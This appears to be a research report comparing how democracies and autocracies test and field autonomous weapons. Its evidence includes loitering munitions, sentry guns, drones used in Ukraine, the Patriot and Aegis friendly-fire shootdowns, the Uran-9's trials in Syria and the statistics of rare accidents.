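Israel's Harpy was probably the first loitering munition. After launch, it flies to an area its operators have chosen and searches for radio signals that match its list of enemy radars. When it finds a match, it dives on the source without further human approval. It is clearly an autonomous weapon under the US directive's definition, because its operators choose the area and the type of target but not the individual radar.

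Israel developed Harpy in the late 1980s, after its air force had used decoys and anti-radar missiles to destroy Syrian air defences in Lebanon in 1982. Harpy was in service by 1994 at the latest. Published histories contain little about how Israel tested it. Detecting targets was relatively simple, because military radars emit distinctive signals. However, the signal does not show who is near the radar, and a test against an isolated transmitter in a desert would not address the risk to people nearby.

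Britain, Germany and the United States started similar projects but cancelled all of them. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the cancellations to cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. In 2017 all four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets alone were Israeli. The four democracies had faced roughly the same choice, but only Israel fielded the weapon. It had recently fought a war in which destroying radars was decisive, and it expected to fight another.

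Watts and Bode name China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers of Harpy. China is a one-party state and the other three had elected governments when they bought it, but each of the four had a well-armed rival. Taiwan, a democracy threatened by a much larger neighbour, has since developed the Chien Hsiang. Analysts describe it as a near-copy of Harpy, though its developers call the resemblance coincidental. They first displayed it in 2017, showed a production-ready version in 2019, and were due to deliver 104 by 2025.

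Owning an autonomous munition does not mean using it autonomously. Harop, a successor to Harpy, can attack radars on its own or other targets under an operator's control. Azerbaijan, an autocracy, used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. According to the reports SIPRI collected, Azerbaijani forces kept an operator in control. They may have had no choice, since a bus emits no radar signal for the munition to detect.

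### Sentry guns

Sentry guns are the class most likely to cause alarm, because they aim at people. SIPRI found only three models, two from South Korea and one from Israel. Both countries developed them to guard dangerous borders.

Samsung completed the SGR-A1 in 2006, and the South Korean army sent it to Iraq and Afghanistan on an experimental basis before retiring it. Israel's Sentry Tech dates from 2007 and guarded the border with Gaza. Both guns use cameras to detect a person and then alert an operator, who can issue a warning and decides whether to fire. SIPRI includes both in a list headed "autonomous engagement", so a count based on that list could confuse guns that detect people with guns that shoot them without an operator's decision. Sources also disagree about where the SGR-A1 was deployed. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that it was never fielded in the demilitarised zone between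 the two Koreas, where the armistice forbids it, but the US military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* ran a headline in 2010 announcing armed robots on that border.

The South Korean company DODAAM introduced the third gun, the Super aEgis II, in 2010. It can detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight, and its designers originally meant it to do everything by itself, including speaking a warning and firing. Prospective buyers objected that it might make mistakes, and DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can shoot. The company reported that every customer had chosen this mode. The reported users include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both absolute or near-absolute monarchies.

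This is weak evidence against the idea that autocracies will accept whatever autonomy a company offers. It comes from the manufacturer, which had a reputation to protect, and it is not clear which buyers complained. The guns also protected air bases in peacetime, where waiting a few seconds for an operator does little harm. None of the three guns has a public record of independent tests of how often it mistakes an animal, a child or a surrendering soldier for an attacker.

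### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia are the fairest pair to compare because they have different kinds of government but are fighting the same war. If the kind of government strongly affected whether a state fields untested weapons, the two countries should differ visibly in how often they do so.

Jamming explains most of the demand for autonomy. An ordinary attack drone needs a radio link to its pilot until it hits, and the link is weakest near the target, where the drone flies low and the enemy's jammers are close. Ukrainian developers therefore added software that locks on to a target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. The software is only semi-autonomous, because the pilot chooses the target. Bondar reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. At the midpoints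 of those ranges, the number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than two. A commander who is running out of drones and pilots therefore gains a great deal from the software even if it has faults.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's government shortened its approval procedure for drones. The manufacturer submits technical documents, the drone goes through brief checks, and the defence ministry gives it a stock number and permits the armed forces to use it. Approval can take only weeks. Many drones also reached the front without approval, through charities, direct purchases by units and workshops run by soldiers. In 2025 the state technology agency Brave1 began offering front-line trials to foreign companies, which can send a prototype to Ukraine, train its users by video call and receive a report on how it performed in combat.

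Such trials are very realistic, since ordinary soldiers use the weapon against a real enemy, but they are much less independent. The unit wants drones, the company wants orders, and nobody keeps a hidden set of test images. Ukraine also rewards units for strikes that they can prove on video, so successes are better recorded than failures. The trials produce the least evidence about the moments when the drone acts alone, because if jamming cuts the link, the video stops and the operators may never find out what the drone's software did next.

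Some Ukrainian drones have reportedly done more than lock on to targets. The defence ministry approved the Saker Scout in September 2023, and its maker told *New Scientist* a month later that the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out some attacks without an operator. Outsiders have not confirmed those attacks, and Ukrainian officials have generally said that a person makes the final decision. If the maker's account is true, a democracy at war fielded an autonomous attack drone more than a year before Russia's best-known example appeared.

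The V2U is a Russian drone that CSIS describes as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy. CSIS does not support this description with wreckage or test results. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published the contents of a captured V2U, including a Chinese-made computer with a powerful Nvidia processor, and reported that the drone finds and selects its own targets. The processor shows that the V2U can analyse images on board, but not whether Russian crews let it choose among any targets it found or gave it a particular one before launch. Ukraine's intelligence service also has a reason to make Russian weapons look advanced, since this strengthens its case for sanctions on electronic parts. There is no public record of how Russia tested the software.

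The history of the Lancet, Russia's most widely used loitering munition, is better documented. Its order of events is unusual:

- June 2019: the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, unveils it at a Russian arms fair.
- By April 2021: Russian special forces have used it against militants in Syria, as shown in footage on state television.
- August 2021: the defence ministry formally agrees its technical requirements, and Russian media report that it is getting ready for state trials.
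- June 2022: officials at Rostec, the parent company, announce its successful use in Ukraine.

Russia thus used the weapon in combat before it had settled what the weapon was supposed to do, so those early missions could not have verified it against an agreed specification. An upgraded version followed even faster, reportedly appearing in Syria in February 2022 and in Ukraine by July. In both cases, Russia appears to have fielded the weapon first and tested it afterwards. Extreme need is a poor excuse in Syria, because Russia was fighting a limited war of choice there.

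American practice with a similar weapon was more orderly. The US Marine Corps chose the Israeli Hero-120 in 2021 after demonstrations, tests and evaluation by users, according to its manufacturer. By November of that year, a version for special forces had completed "extensive trials" with more than a dozen munitions. A dozen is a small sample, because a munition that fails one time in five would get through 12 flights without a failure about 7 percent of the time. South Korea had sent its sentry gun to two war zones as an experiment, so limited trials in other countries' wars are not unique to autocracies, although Russia seems to have relied on them more.

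The extent of the Lancet's autonomy is also doubtful. ZALA Aero advertised that it could locate and strike a target by itself, and Rostec's chief executive made a similar claim in November 2022. But Watts and Bode note that it sends live video to an operator, who can steer it by hand, and that its targeting software seems to have been designed mainly for stationary objects. A training centre run by the manufacturer reportedly digitised the whole map of Ukraine to train operators, which suggests that the weapon needed them. Later wreckage and video suggest that newer Lancets can lock on to a target late in flight, much like Ukrainian drones.

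On this evidence, Russia and Ukraine look more alike than the usual contrast between them implies. Both test weapons at the front, both rely heavily on software that follows a target a person has chosen, and each has at least one drone that may choose its own targets. Russia's early use of the Lancet is evidence of a real difference, but Ukraine's quick approvals and the Saker Scout are evidence against one. Ukraine publishes much more about its procedures, so its shortcuts are easier to find.

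### Libya and Gaza

In 2021 many newspapers reported that a drone had hunted down people in Libya without human control. The story came from a short passage in a report by a UN panel of experts. The passage covered fighting in March 2020, when forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, attacked retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, and described it as a "fire, forget and find" weapon, programmed to attack without a data link.

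The passage is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. It lists the Kargu-2 alongside other drones, so it is unclear which of them attacked the convoys. It describes what the Kargu-2 was programmed to do but gives no evidence that it operated that way on a particular day, and it does not link the drone to a specific death. The panel had photographs of Kargu-2 wreckage, which confirm that the weapon was in Libya but not who or what chose its targets. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later insisted that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and STM had earlier advertised the drone's autonomous abilities. The case shows that a Turkish weapon with some autonomous functions reached a war zone early, but not that Turkey or its allies fielded an autonomous weapon without testing it.

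Debate about Israeli operations in Gaza since October 2023 mostly concerns software that recommends targets. Lavender, the best-known program, marked people as suspected militants, and officers then decided whether to bomb them with ordinary aircraft. Such software is not a weapon under the US directive's definition, although its testing matters greatly to the people it names.

Israel has used some weapons with real autonomy around Gaza. The Trophy system protects its tanks, and SIPRI found no reports of civilian casualties from its use there in 2014. In 2021 the army reportedly used a group of small drones that searched together for rocket crews. Its soldiers also have rifle sights that delay the shot until a computer predicts a hit, but the soldier still picks the target and holds the trigger. The remote-controlled guns on the border depended on cameras and communications, and on October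 7, 2023 Hamas disabled many of them with cheap drones that dropped explosives. Any testing of the guns had evidently not prepared the army for that attack. Israel has adopted new weapons quickly in Gaza, but there is little public evidence that it lets them choose human targets.

### American and Chinese drones

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator programme to field drones much faster. She promised several thousand cheap autonomous drones within two years, mainly to deter China. By the deadline the Pentagon had reportedly delivered hundreds. One of the first models chosen, the Switchblade 600, is a loitering munition whose operator selects the target, so the drones delivered were not necessarily autonomous weapons. Critics blamed the shortfall on high prices, slow production and unreliable technology. If unreliability was part of the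 cause, at least some drones that did not work well were kept from the troops.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. The Pentagon has fielded some drones quickly. It displayed LUCAS, a long-range attack drone that resembles the Iranian Shahed, in July 2025, and a squadron had it in the Middle East by December. Public descriptions of LUCAS's autonomy mainly concern flight and coordination and do not establish that it selects targets.

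On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable from a November 30 memorandum. The Pentagon is to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by January 7, and have the command working in an initial form by October 1, 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

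The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed weapons and keep adapting them. None of the milestones Vincent describes concerns testing. The armed services' ordinary test rules would presumably still apply, but the command is also meant to have some of the powers of an armed service. If those include arranging its own tests, it would be responsible for both fielding drones quickly and finding out whether they work. As of early December 2026 the command does not exist, so it is evidence of what American leaders want rather than of anything they have fielded.

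China has displayed many weapons, but little information is available about their use. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the People's Liberation Army showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and armed ground robots. Chinese officials said that the equipment in the parade was in active service. Outsiders could not easily check this, and they could not assess the software by watching the parade. Units might also have received only a few examples for trials, which this comparison does not count as fielding even if officials describe it as active service.

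The better documented Chinese weapons are older or less autonomous. They include the automatic naval guns, the imported Harpy, a similar Chinese munition that the army paraded in 2017, and several loitering munitions that companies offer for export. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has lacked both Ukraine's need to approve weapons quickly and its opportunity to test them in combat. It is hard to tell from the public record whether China's leaders are waiting for better results or fielding large numbers of drones with little testing.

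### War, threat, industry and regime type

SIPRI's appendix allows a rough check on how much regime type matters. Of the 49 systems that could attack alone, 35 had at least one recorded user in 2017. Counted by the country that made them, with joint projects credited to each partner, they are distributed as follows among the 12 states that SIPRI searched:

| State | Autonomous systems with a user |
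|---|---|
| Israel | 8 |
| Russia, including Soviet designs | 7 |
| United States | 5 |
| France | 5 |
| Germany | 4 |
| Italy | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 |
| Sweden | 1 |
| China | 1 |
| India | 0 |
| Japan | 0 |

The ten democracies average 3 systems each and the two autocracies average 4. That difference is much smaller than the range within each group, which is 0 to 8 among the democracies and 1 to 7 among the autocracies. The averages are weak evidence because there are only two autocracies, one of them secretive. But a strong effect of regime type would be hard to reconcile with Israel having the most systems and China having among the fewest.

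The level of threat each state faced fits these histories better. Israel fielded Harpy after a war against radar-guided missiles. South Korea and Israel built guns to guard hostile borders. Ukraine and Russia turned to autonomous guidance when jamming made ordinary drones unreliable. The American change of mind on active protection is especially useful evidence, because the country, its form of government and the basic technology stayed the same while the threat grew.

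Being at war predicts the fielding of autonomous weapons less reliably than facing a particular threat does. The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan when it cancelled its last autonomous loitering munitions. Its enemies there had no radars to attack, so those wars created little need for such weapons. This explanation risks being circular, because almost any purchase can be explained afterwards by some threat. A proper test would first measure the threat, for example by counting a rival's anti-tank missiles or jammers, and then check which states fielded the matching weapon and how soon.

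Industry mainly determines who can make autonomous weapons. At least 89 countries have automatic air defences, but far fewer produce them, and Qatar could buy a sentry gun without designing one. Industry may matter more for newer drones, since an army that depends on a foreign supplier cannot rewrite the software every two weeks, as Ukraine's many small manufacturers can. But industrial capacity is not sufficient, since Britain, Germany and the United States all had the industry to finish their anti-radar munitions and chose not to.

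The evidence so far covers who fields autonomous weapons, but not how thoroughly they were tested first, which can't be inferred from how early a state fielded them. The histories give dated trials for Phalanx and Goalkeeper, an approximate sequence for the Lancet, and manufacturers' statements for the Hero-120, but almost nothing about testing for Harpy, the sentry guns and the V2U. The Lancet is the clearest case of a state using a weapon in combat before its formal trials. One such case from Russia, compared with Ukraine's similar practice a few years later under much greater pressure, is too little evidence to establish a general difference between autocracies and democracies.

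## Accidents and failed trials compared

Accident investigators often reconstruct the testing that fielding histories leave out, and try to establish what the weapon did, what its crew believed and whether anyone had seen the fault before. The most useful comparison is between two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can fire automatically, and crews of both have shot down aircraft by mistake. The two services answer to the same government, so regime type cannot explain any difference between them.

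### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. He considers the mode reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fired only in a nuclear war, but not for Patriot, which works lower in the sky among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for manual control.

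In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what went wrong:

1. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly, was not answering. It had passed a check before take-off. Investigators suspected a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.
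2. As the Tornado descended, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have.
3. The battery's encrypted challenge got no answer. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.
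4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms. They fired and killed both airmen.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

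Commanders then put the launchers on standby to allow a second check before any shot, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the crews to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired at once. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

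The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It found three main shortfalls. The IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war crews engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

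The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did damage. The benefit of letting Patriot fire at possible anti-radiation missiles was less clear. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so nearly any aircraft in the air was American or British.

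Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to *Machine Failing*, the Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. A known timing error had also gone uncorrected in 1991, when it kept a Patriot battery from stopping an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Technicians had already written a software patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

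Ignoring an adverse test result is among the better signs of high risk tolerance, and the Army had 12 years between the two wars to act. But Hawley, who had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, thinks success in the Gulf War made the Army complacent, and it went on to cut crews' training and experience. If he is right, Army leaders underestimated the chance of a failure rather than knowingly accepting a high one.

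### Scharre's case for Aegis

Scharre argues that the Navy has learned to use Aegis safely, much as high-reliability theory would predict, and that the Army in 2003 had not learned to do the same with Patriot. The differences he describes are mostly in who controls the automation:

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules for automatic fire | Designers, years in advance | The ship's own officers, before each deployment |
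| Choice of settings | A handful of modes | Separate rules for different threats |
| Who decides | A junior officer, in the Tornado case | The captain, who can delegate only in writing |
| Crew's attitude to the automation | Trust | Suspicion |

When an Aegis ship reaches its area of operations, the crew tests the rules with the weapons locked to see whether anything in the area would make the system fire by mistake. At a Navy training centre, Scharre also watched sailors fire simulated missiles. Even in fully automatic mode, an officer kept a hand on the key that cuts power to the weapons and switched them off again after each shot.

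Hawley told Scharre that the Navy had spent a lot of money to avoid another accident like that of the USS Vincennes in 1988. Aegis crews also use their system every day at sea, whereas Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. The Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages demanding training.

These differences in authority and training are good evidence that two services of one state can treat similar automation differently, because they don't depend on a count of accidents. It is harder to show that the Navy's methods made Aegis safer in combat, because a demonstration at a training centre shows a crew at its best.

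### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. They reported that it was descending towards them, although Aegis had correctly recorded it climbing. When nobody answered their radio warnings, the captain ordered the crew to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

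Scharre attributes the disaster to human error and thinks that more automation might have helped. The airliner was on a normal commercial route with its IFF equipment working, so an automatic system following well-written rules should not have fired at it. Ding's *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the design. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare altitude readings during a battle. An engineer with combat experience had unsuccessfully argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have given the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, which would explain why the crew thought the airliner was descending.

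The testing of Aegis also had gaps. Three weeks after the shootdown, GAO published a review it had begun the year before. It reported that some of the testing had been done at a land site that could not fire missiles, and with a version of Aegis that differed from the one in service. In trials at sea, crews could roughly predict when and from which direction a mock attack would come. Aegis had gone through years of trials, but they were not very realistic, so the Navy of the 1980s does not look much more careful than the Army.

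By 2003, therefore, the Navy's disaster was 15 years in the past, while the Army was only then experiencing its own. Afterwards, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire and began training crews on false alarms. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades. By his account, the Navy reacted to its disaster more thoroughly than the Army did.

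When Scharre published his book, no Aegis ship had repeated the Vincennes disaster in nearly thirty years. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea after mistaking them for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

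Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The ship's data link to other units had failed for about three hours that evening, and its IFF system had been breaking down for weeks, but the crew believed both were working. The officer monitoring the battle for the carrier group gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected Aegis ships in general, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown.

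The accident weakens Scharre's argument in two ways. First, the crew trusted faulty equipment, as the Patriot crews had. Second, an experienced captain made the final decision, as on the Vincennes, so leaving that decision to a senior officer doesn't reliably prevent a mistake. But neither Aegis accident resulted from a crew letting the computer fire on its own, the danger that the Navy's rules on automatic fire were meant to control.

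### Differences in mission and exposure

Aegis's long record without accidents is limited evidence that the system is safe. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic firing rules switched on. Months spent that way don't test the safety of the automatic mode. Few Aegis crews had to fight off repeated air attacks before the Houthi campaign began in late 2023. More than 30 American warships then took part in sustained combat, and one of them shot down a friendly jet within about 14 months.

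The Navy still had far fewer mistaken shootdowns per attack. By that night the Houthis had tried to attack its ships more than 200 times, and the Navy had made one mistaken shootdown, while Patriot had made two in a war with nine enemy missiles. If both services made such mistakes at the same rate per attack, a split this favourable to the Navy would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

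Friendly flights would be a better measure of exposure, since friendly aircraft are the ones at risk. By that measure, Patriot's rate was about one shootdown in 20,000 sorties, although many of those flights never came near a battery. A proper comparison would need the number of friendly flights within range of each system and how many of them had working IFF equipment.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had poor communications and about a minute to decide, while the Vincennes crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Giving Patriot crews the Navy's training would probably have helped, but it would not have given them more time or the missing identification codes.

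### Russia's Uran-9

Hawley told Scharre that he expected Russia to favour lethality over safety, judging by its army's tolerance of casualties. Scharre supports this with the accident record of Soviet and Russian submarines, which is far worse than the American one. Submarine accidents are only indirect evidence about robots, but Russia has also tried an armed ground robot in combat, and a Russian official publicly described the results.

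The Uran-9 is a small tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Russia tried it in Syria, and in April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a defence ministry institute, reported the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* lists the main faults:

- Operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings.
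- They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- Its sensors could identify targets no more than 2 kilometres away, and one of them often gave false signals.
- The cannon was slow to fire six times and failed completely once.
- It could not fire accurately on the move, so it had to stop to shoot.
- Its wheels and suspension needed frequent repairs in the field.

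Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots could not yet do their jobs in conventional combat. Most of the faults in the Uran-9's Syrian trial were in radio links and machinery, not in software that chooses targets. *From Hype to Humiliation*, by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes the Uran-9 as mainly remote-controlled, with limited ability to engage enemy forces by itself. Engineers could have found many of the faults on a Russian range with a few buildings and a rough track, which suggests that the robot reached Syria after too little testing at home.

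Sam Bendett, a specialist in Russian military robots at the research organisation CNA, called the report a "candid admission" in a June 2018 article for the American Foreign Policy Council. Defence researchers in an autocracy had recorded how often a prestigious weapon failed, and one of them told an audience about the failures. This counts against the idea that bad news never gets past the officers responsible.

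It is less clear whether the army learned from the criticism. About six months later, according to Task & Purpose, the manufacturer's director announced that the army had adopted the Uran-9 for combat use. Engineers may have repaired the worst faults by then, or the army may have accepted the robot despite those faults. Accepting it unrepaired would be strong evidence of risk tolerance, but only a later test report could confirm that this happened.

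Evidence from other Russian projects is also mixed. Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit* describes the delivery to eastern Ukraine of Marker, a robot that could plan its own route but had never been in combat. But an article in War on the Rocks predicted that many Russian robots would stay in testing for some time. Bendett told Breaking Defense (2021) that the American and Russian programmes were much alike, since both were very ambitious and their machines still needed constant supervision.

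### Failed trials in other countries

American uncrewed systems have also failed in tests. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and a second had hit it and jumped over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both incidents to a mixture of software faults and human error. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

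In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen drone boats using software from Anduril, an American weapons company, had stopped moving during a Navy exercise that May. Sailors warned in writing that people could die if nobody fixed the problems. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development. That defence is reasonable for a trial, but weaker if safety observers are in danger or the Navy buys the boats anyway.

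The same newspaper reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius loitering munitions in 2024 because the weapons crashed and missed their targets. Ukraine badly needed drones at the time, so wartime need does not always lead an army to keep an unreliable weapon. Ukraine has nevertheless kept fielding ground robots that the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says have serious limits.

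In a well-documented Israeli case from March 2018, the Iron Dome rocket-defence system launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. Nobody was hurt. The army admitted the mistake and blamed oversensitive settings. The case resembles the Patriot accidents because the automation treated something harmless to it as an incoming missile.

Evidence about Chinese weapons comes mostly from foreign users. In 2019 a Pentagon inspector general reported that Iraq had more than ten Chinese-made CH-4 drones, but only one was fully fit for missions. The CH-4 is remotely piloted and the main problem was maintenance, so this case reveals little about how China tests autonomous weapons.

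### The arithmetic of rare accidents

Even complete records would rarely settle which state or service is safer, because serious accidents are uncommon. Suppose a weapon has a chance *p* of causing an accident each time a unit uses it. The chance of no accidents in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

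*e*⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so *np* = 3.0 and *p* = 3/*n*.

After 1,000 uses without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. It would take 30,000 uses without an accident to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Comparing two armies takes many more. Suppose one army's drones cause an accident in 1 of every 10,000 uses and another's in 2 of every 10,000. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. These choices correspond to the standard values 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of uses needed on each side is

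*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)²

= 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001

≈ 235,000.

The first army would have about 24 accidents in that many uses and the second about 47. Detecting even a tenfold difference, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, would take roughly 11,000 uses by each army. Small drones in Ukraine may reach such numbers, but jamming often makes it hard to tell why one failed.

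The Patriot record shows that a few accidents give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. By the standard calculation for rare events, two shootdowns in one war are consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per war, a 30-fold range.

These calculations also assume that each use is independent, which is doubtful for software. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) points out that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, whereas a whole fleet of autonomous weapons can share one fault. A thousand flights in similar conditions may therefore repeat the same few situations and miss the one that would make every drone fail.

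A single "use" can also differ greatly in duration and area searched. Scharre compares HARM, an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, with Harpy, which can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Harpy therefore has over 30 times as long per flight to find a wrong target. If both had one accident per 1,000 launches, Harpy would be much safer per hour in the air.

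### Who investigates and publishes

Britain and the United States publish more about their military accidents than most countries, but not everything. The Defense Science Board released a short summary of its Patriot findings and kept the full report classified. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) published the Gettysburg findings almost a year after the shootdown, but withheld names, punishments and many of the conclusions. Investigators found that aircrew had already shared part of the story on social media because they thought nobody was acting to prevent another shootdown.

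Britain gives Parliament a plain-language summary of serious military aircraft accidents, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary*. The Tornado inquiry took 12 months, and publication took another two. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay partly to trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use. If close allies have that difficulty, an outside researcher has little hope of reconstructing a Chinese or Russian accident in similar detail.

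Two open governments can also publish different causes for the same accident. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF equipment, as Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted at the time. The British board listed eight contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot or its crew. A database would therefore attribute the accident to the British aircraft or to the American weapon and its crew, depending on which account it used.

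Russia's defence ministry does not appear to have published a comparable account of the Uran-9 trial, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from one conference talk. The military may still keep more candid records and study its failures closely in private. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* describes internal military documents that report poor thermal cameras and short battery range in newer robots.

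A longer list of failures can be a sign of more care. Suppose two navies buy the same drone boat, which fails in 1 percent of easy trials and 20 percent of hard ones. The first navy runs 100 easy trials and records one failure. The second runs 100 hard trials, records 20 failures, and repairs the faults it finds. The second navy has recorded more failures but will probably field the better boat. Its longer list would be a bad sign only if it fielded the boat without the repairs.

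The time between discovering a fault and correcting it is more informative than the number of failures. The US military had seen Patriot's IFF problems in exercises before 2003 but did not fix them. Sailors on the Gettysburg knew for weeks that their IFF system was unreliable, but the warning did not properly reach their commanders, and the Navy corrected the software only after losing a jet. For the Uran-9, this delay is unknown because only the date of discovery is public, not that of any repair.

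## Surveys and experiments with officers, experts and the public

Accident records seldom show how much danger the people in charge were willing to accept. Surveys and experiments could measure this risk tolerance separately from need, although most are given to people who will never decide whether to field a weapon.

### Chinese defence experts

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined what Chinese specialists write for one another about military AI. Bresnick searched a Chinese database of academic papers for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant results, he read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology. People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry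 engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the rest gave no affiliation.

Many authors doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war. They complained that nobody can fully explain a neural network's decisions or predict its behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings. They feared that autonomous weapons would attack civilians or their own side, and that false alarms or a loss of control could start or escalate a war. They also expected soldiers to make poor use of machines they did not trust, or refuse to use them.

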